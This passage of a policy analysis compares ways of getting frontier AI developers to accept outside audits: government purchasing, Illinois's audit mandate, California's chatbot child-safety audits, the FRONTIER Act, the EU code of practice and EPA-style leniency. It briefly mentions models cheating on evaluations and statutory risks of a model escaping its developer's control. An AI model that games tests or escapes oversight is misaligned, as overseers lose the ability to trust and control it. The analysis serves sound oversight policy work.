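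Tests for AI models are not settled either. A company applying for Cyber Essentials knows which five controls it needs, while evaluators of AI models still disagree about whether to count cheating as failure. Governments do not have to wait for a standard to dominate the market. LEED was only emerging as the leading standard when Californian cities adopted it, and Simcoe and Toffel doubt that their results would carry over to a mature one. But LEED was already written down, and architects could learn it. A government that chose an AI test now could commit the industry to a poor one. Simcoe and Toffel consider this danger greatest when companies wrote the standard to avoid stricter regulation.

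A handful of developers supply frontier models, so the government could find itself in the position it was in with Ford. If it made a demanding evaluation a condition of purchase and two of the developers refused, agencies would either lose much of the best technology or drop the condition, as the Pentagon did with CMMC. A condition that the leading developers already meet, such as hiring the outside auditor they promised under the White House accord, would be easier to enforce but add little testing.

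Government is also a small customer for AI developers. It accounted for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, according to a figure that Simcoe and Toffel cite, but the Pentagon's contract ceiling for Anthropic is only about 0.3% of the company's yearly revenue. Public bodies may, however, be the main buyers of specialised products, such as military planning software or systems that decide on benefits.

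An AI developer sells much the same model to everyone, as computer manufacturers did in 1993, so a fault fixed for a federal buyer is usually fixed for other customers too. This does not hold if the government gets a separate version, as the military sometimes does.

The shortage of evaluators also resembles the shortage of trained architects. Few organisations can test frontier models, partly because few customers pay them to, and a steady flow of government contracts could draw more people into the field. Training would take much longer than studying for the LEED exam, so the contracts would have to last. Under CMMC, firms trained assessors for a requirement that the Pentagon then withdrew. American AI purchasing rules have been just as unstable, since the first Biden memo lasted only about a year.

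The airbag purchase may be the most useful precedent for a buyer with so little market power. NHTSA paid for the safety feature, put the cars on the road and recorded what happened, without threatening to exclude anyone. An agency could likewise pay evaluators to test the models it uses and publish the results for hospitals and schools that cannot run their own tests. On a $200 million contract, a $6 million testing programme would add 3% to the cost. The developer would still have to give the evaluators enough access, and the government's only willing seller might again want a higher price the following year.

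## Testing required by law, and rewards offered by regulators

The US government promoted airbags by buying cars that had them, but it also made safety equipment compulsory. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, with no reward for doing so.

Rewarding a company for an audit that the law already requires produces no extra testing. But a legal duty covers only what legislators defined. It doesn't make a company test more deeply than the law demands or report its own faults, and developers may fight the law before it passes. Regulators can reward deeper testing and self-reporting with lighter penalties, and legislators can win developers' support by exempting them from other laws.

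### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and went further than both by requiring independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

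These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

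The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, which include a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor doesn't have to test the model. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but the act sets no minimum amount of third-party assessment.

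The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors need experience working with experts in frontier safety, but they don't need a state licence. They can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

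A developer owes no penalty for a bad report alone, but if it breaks its own framework or skips the audit, it can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic, with reported revenue of $65 billion a year, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If an audit cost $2 million, as in the earlier example, a developer would save money by skipping the first one, although it would have to explain the missing report.

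Injury lawsuits may worry developers more. The act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it preserves their existing remedies and offers audited companies no protection in court. Illinois courts generally treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. If an auditor reported that a developer had departed from its framework before a disaster, the victims' lawyers could start from a public document. The act makes developers bear this cost, called K in the earlier example.

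Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that developers' liability may be the main thing that keeps the audits honest. He expects auditors to compete by giving clients the least trouble, which would leave only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit to discourage a developer from hiring a lenient one. He thinks the Illinois provisions are well designed, but the act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, and he doubts that the state has the capacity to run such a technical programme. If he is right about lawsuits, a liability shield for audited companies would weaken the audits as well as victims' claims.

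The delay until 2028 should help with the supply of auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the safety field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

### Child-safety audits in California

California's SB 1119 takes the same approach to companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. *A Victory for Children*, from Steve Padilla's office, announced that the legislature had passed the bill, which its authors call Adam's Law, with strong bipartisan support and sent it to Governor Newsom. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the bill requires a yearly assessment of the risks to children and an independent audit of the operator's compliance. An earlier version, described in CalMatters' *SB 1119*, would have applied from July 2027 and required operators to assess a chatbot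 before releasing or substantially changing it.

Auditing these products is easier than auditing catastrophic risk because the harms are common enough to count. An auditor could hold 3,000 test conversations while posing as a 13-year-old. If the chatbot never encouraged self-harm, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate in such conversations was below 0.1%. But a compliance audit could also consist mostly of checking the operator's own documents, so its value depends heavily on what auditors choose to do.

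Unlike the Illinois act, SB 1119 keeps the audit reports confidential. Confidentiality gives operators less to fear from a frank report, but it also prevents parents from using the reports to choose a safer chatbot. A regulator could still reward publication, for instance by listing the operators that release their full reports.

### Audits in exchange for state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock points out that the moratorium would have replaced state laws with essentially nothing. By contrast, the draft Great American AI Act, offered in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have developers accept federal audits in exchange for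 Congress displacing some state laws.

As Bullock describes the draft, CAISI would become a regulator and oversee private verifiers that regularly judge whether developers' precautions are adequate. In exchange, the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Lori Trahan's office, this displacement would end after three years and would not affect general laws, common-law remedies or laws on the use of AI. McGuireWoods reads the draft the same way in *The Great American AI Act* (2026). An injured person could therefore still sue an audited developer.

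Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to drop the draft's displacement of state law.

Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to displace state law, so nobody can predict how many state laws courts would strike down. He would accept a direct exchange in which federal audits, disclosure and incident reports replaced the matching state rules and nothing else. He also found that a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the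 findings, apparently without penalty.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors moved towards that direct exchange in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (as Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) records). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of scrutiny for frontier developers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

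| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Unlike Illinois auditors, the licensed verifier has to judge whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would send its reports, due at least every six months, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first.

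A developer that refused to hire a verifier or blocked its access would face a fine of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A year's refusal could cost $365 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first missed audit in Illinois. Courts could also order the developer to comply.

Much of the weakness Bullock found in the June draft remains. After a report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The bill would fine the developer for not replying, but apparently not for replying that it would change nothing. The verifier would then give the government an unfavourable opinion through the developer's own report. The Commerce Department could perhaps close this gap, because its rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory. If the danger were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend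 the model.

### Who gets protection in court

The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifier in court but contains no liability shield for the developer. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless wilful misconduct by the verifier caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, a small non-profit might refuse the work, because it could never pay for a catastrophe. But a verifier that carelessly missed a fault would owe its victims nothing.

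The verifier's main legal reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless the verifier could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored. This is fairer than Ohio's rule, under which a verifier can lose its licence without being at fault. But the exception may encourage verifiers to list every weakness they can imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

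The bill's clause on state law might still help developers in court. States could not enforce any law "or other requirement" that placed new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. In the medical device cases, the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict as a state requirement. A developer could therefore argue that a verdict against it for failing to get an outside test imposes an obligation concerning outside audits. The argument would probably fail, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws, which include negligence law. But the June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies and this clause does not mention them, which leaves a doubt that one added sentence would remove.

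### What developers would gain

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's clause on state law targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Relief from those three laws alone is worth little, because their requirements are nearly identical, according to MultiState. Developers gain more from being exempt from laws that other states might pass later, and the FRONTIER Act, unlike the June draft, sets no end date on that exemption.

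The bill would apparently leave voluntary schemes in place, since rewarding verification without requiring it places no obligation on developers. Ohio could still pass HB 628, and California's SB 813 could stay in force. The bill also exempts state purchasing rules and laws protecting minors, so SB 1119 should survive too. States could no longer require audits for catastrophic risk, but they could still encourage them by offering developers protection in court. This is odd, because that protection costs victims money, while an audit requirement would not.

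The FRONTIER Act would also protect developers from sudden federal action. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Under the act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90 unless renewed, and developers would get a hearing and later a court review.

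The new procedure could be worth far more to a developer than any liability shield in the earlier examples. Revenue of $65 billion a year is about $178 million a day. If the blocked models earned a tenth of that, a 19-day shutdown like the one in June would cost about $340 million in sales. The procedure wouldn't prevent every shutdown, but it would make a mistaken one easier to challenge.

Anthropic has proposed a similar exchange in a draft federal bill. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and would report imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and other federal agencies could not suspend one. The bill would override some state laws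 on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts mentions no protection against damages claims in its summary of the private draft.

### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

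| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | Injury lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | Three years | Expressly preserved |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Probably preserved as general law |
| Trahan's reported rewrite, November 2026 | Only less strict laws | Not public | Not public |
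| Anthropic's draft, autumn 2026 | Some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Not public | Not public |

Courts might struggle to decide which law is stricter, because each requires audits of some companies that the other does not. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. Illinois's fines are much lower for both companies.

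The Illinois act already has a way to avoid duplicate requirements. If a federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports, the state's emergency management agency must list that law, and developers can then comply with the Illinois act by following the federal one. A developer that breaks the federal rules also breaks the Illinois act, so the state's attorney general can still enforce them. Trahan could therefore offer developers a single set of audit rules without displacing the Illinois act, though they would still face both federal and state enforcement.

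The rewrite gives developers less, so they have less reason to support it. It also needs Republican votes, because Democrats' 56 seats in the Senate are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The firm also lists bills that would increase developers' liability. One is the CLAIM Act, which would create a right to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. Its sponsor, Trahan, is also the FRONTIER Act's main Democratic sponsor, and seems unlikely to add a liability shield to that bill.

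### What European developers earn by signing

The European Union's AI Act requires testing and rewards developers who do it in an approved way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and it requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. In 2025, independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply to every developer that sells such a model in the EU.

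A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must show that it has another adequate method. The European Commission also said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and warned that other companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For the first year, it treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

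Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but the act doesn't specify how much they should reduce it. Signing the code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that a formal European standard will provide, and it has no effect on damages claims under the revised Product Liability Directive.

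The act lets developers test models internally, but the code's safety chapter asks for more outside testing. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They are also exempt if they looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but they must then allow for the added uncertainty in their own risk assessment.

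After releasing a model, covered developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to its strongest version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure. The Pentagon and the state of Illinois have no comparable rule to protect outside testers.

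Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. The code attracted most Western frontier developers with a modest reward, although several already worked with outside evaluators.

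The exceptions could weaken the commitment. A developer can decide that its new model is as safe as the previous one, or plausibly say that it could not find an evaluator because there are too few. But if the Commission lacks the information to judge compliance, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access for them. A developer that expects this has more reason to arrange a serious outside test itself.

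### Leniency for companies that report themselves

The EPA has offered lighter penalties for honest self-examination since 1995. Its policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing*, which it revised in 2000, applies when a company finds that it has broken an environmental rule and reports it. The main conditions are:

- the company found the violation through an audit or a system for checking its own compliance;
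- no law or permit required the monitoring that revealed it;
- the company reported it within 21 days of discovery, before an inspector or a plaintiff would have found it;
- it corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and took steps to prevent another;
- the violation did not cause serious harm and was not a repeat.

A company that meets every condition doesn't pay the part of the fine based on the seriousness of the violation. If it found the problem by chance, it pays a quarter of that part. EPA still collects whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so a polluter can't profit by delaying compliance and then confessing.

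EPA gives no discount for violations that a company was legally required to look for. If Illinois copied the policy for AI developers, a developer could not earn leniency for faults that its compulsory annual audit revealed, but it could for faults it found through deeper tests that nobody had ordered.

Whether a company reports its own violation depends on how likely it is to be caught otherwise. Suppose a factory saves $40,000 by skipping a pollution control, and the full penalty is $340,000, which consists of those savings plus $300,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If the factory confesses, it pays only the $40,000. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is $34,000, so silence is slightly cheaper. At a 25% chance, the expected penalty rises to $85,000, and confessing is much cheaper. Waiving the entire $300,000 is the largest discount possible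 without letting the company keep its savings, but it makes confessing cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 12%.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found this pattern in data on disclosures under the EPA policy, which they analyzed in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also more likely if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. A regulator that offers leniency while cutting inspections may therefore get few disclosures.

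Their later study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), followed industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had poor records or had been explicitly threatened with sanctions when they made it, perhaps because companies that promise under duress do the minimum. AI developers made many of their commitments in September 2026 under heavy political pressure, so there is some reason to worry about how long those commitments will last.

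Leniency did have benefits. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators moved inspections away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that those facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Because disclosure was voluntary, some of the improvement may have come from managers who had already decided to do better.

The policy also drew many reports of trivial violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), compared self-reported violations with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and found that the self-reported ones were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork. An AI regulator that judged its success by the number of disclosures could make the same mistake, rewarding a developer for reporting a late transparency document while a serious fault in its monitoring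 stayed secret.

### What leniency could be worth to an AI developer

A discount on a fine is worth no more than the fine the company expects to pay. The table applies three laws to a developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue that breaks a rule for 100 days. It assumes the largest possible fine and, as a guess, a 5% chance of discovery.

| Law | Largest fine | Average cost at a 5% chance of discovery |
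|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | $50,000 |
| FRONTIER Act | $100 million | $5 million |
| EU AI Act | $1.95 billion | $97.5 million |

In the earlier example, a developer without legal protection or government sales needed another $5 million in incentives to accept a $6 million testing programme. Forgiving the whole Illinois fine would cover 1% of that shortfall. Signing the European code would cover all of it even if it reduced a fine by only a tenth, since that reduction would be worth nearly $10 million a year. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, so the real figures would be lower, but the differences between the laws are large enough that they would remain.

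This kind of reward also takes no money from victims, because fines go to the state. To use leniency, a legislature first needs large fines and a real chance of detecting violations. Illinois has neither yet. Its officials must review developers' incident reports, but the act gives them no inspectors, so they will rely mostly on those reports, whistleblowers and the auditors that developers hire.

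### The case for mandates

A mandate reaches developers that no reasonable reward would attract. The careless developer in the earlier example refused testing even when accepting it would have removed 60% of its liability. Without that protection, testing would save it $3 million and cost it $9 million, so an expected penalty of more than $6 million a year for refusing would change its decision. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could easily exceed that amount, and people harmed by the developer would keep their right to full compensation.

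A mandate can also weaken one reason to avoid a thorough test, the worry that a rival will release its model first, because the rival has to wait too. That may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic both supported compulsory audits in Illinois without liability protection, though the low fines must have helped.

The best evidence that compulsory checks can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, and David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the selection was random, the result does not depend on which companies wanted an inspection.

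Those inspectors worked for the state and could impose penalties. The pollution audits in Gujarat were compulsory too, but the factories chose and paid the auditors, who missed most of the violations. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also let the developer choose its auditor, so the reports they require may not be trustworthy.

### The case for incentives

The main argument for incentives is still that legislators don't know what to require. Illinois settled for an audit of whether developers follow rules they largely write themselves. A law requiring a particular test could be out of date before the first audit. A reward can be tied to testing by whichever evaluators have the best current methods, provided that a competent body decides what qualifies.

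A mandate cannot guarantee cooperation, since an Illinois developer can obey the law while forbidding its auditor to take notes. Incentives can cover smaller companies that a mandate exempts, such as a start-up that builds a health assistant on a larger developer's model.

These arguments support rewarding developers for going beyond the legal minimum. They give less support to rewarding compliance with the minimum, and very little to limiting victims' damages as the reward when a regulator could reduce large fines instead. Supporters of liability protection might answer that Congress has not required audits and may not do so soon, so a state has to use whatever will persuade developers now. That argument was stronger before Illinois passed a mandate with the support of two leading developers.

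Regulators could combine the two approaches by adopting EPA's conditions. A developer would get a reduced fine only for a fault it found through testing beyond the compulsory audit and reported before the auditor did. The reduction could be larger if the developer let outsiders choose the tests and publish the results. Illinois's attorney general might be able to adopt such a policy without new legislation, because the act already ties each penalty to the severity of the violation. However, the first fine is capped at $1 million, so few developers would change their testing to get the reduction.
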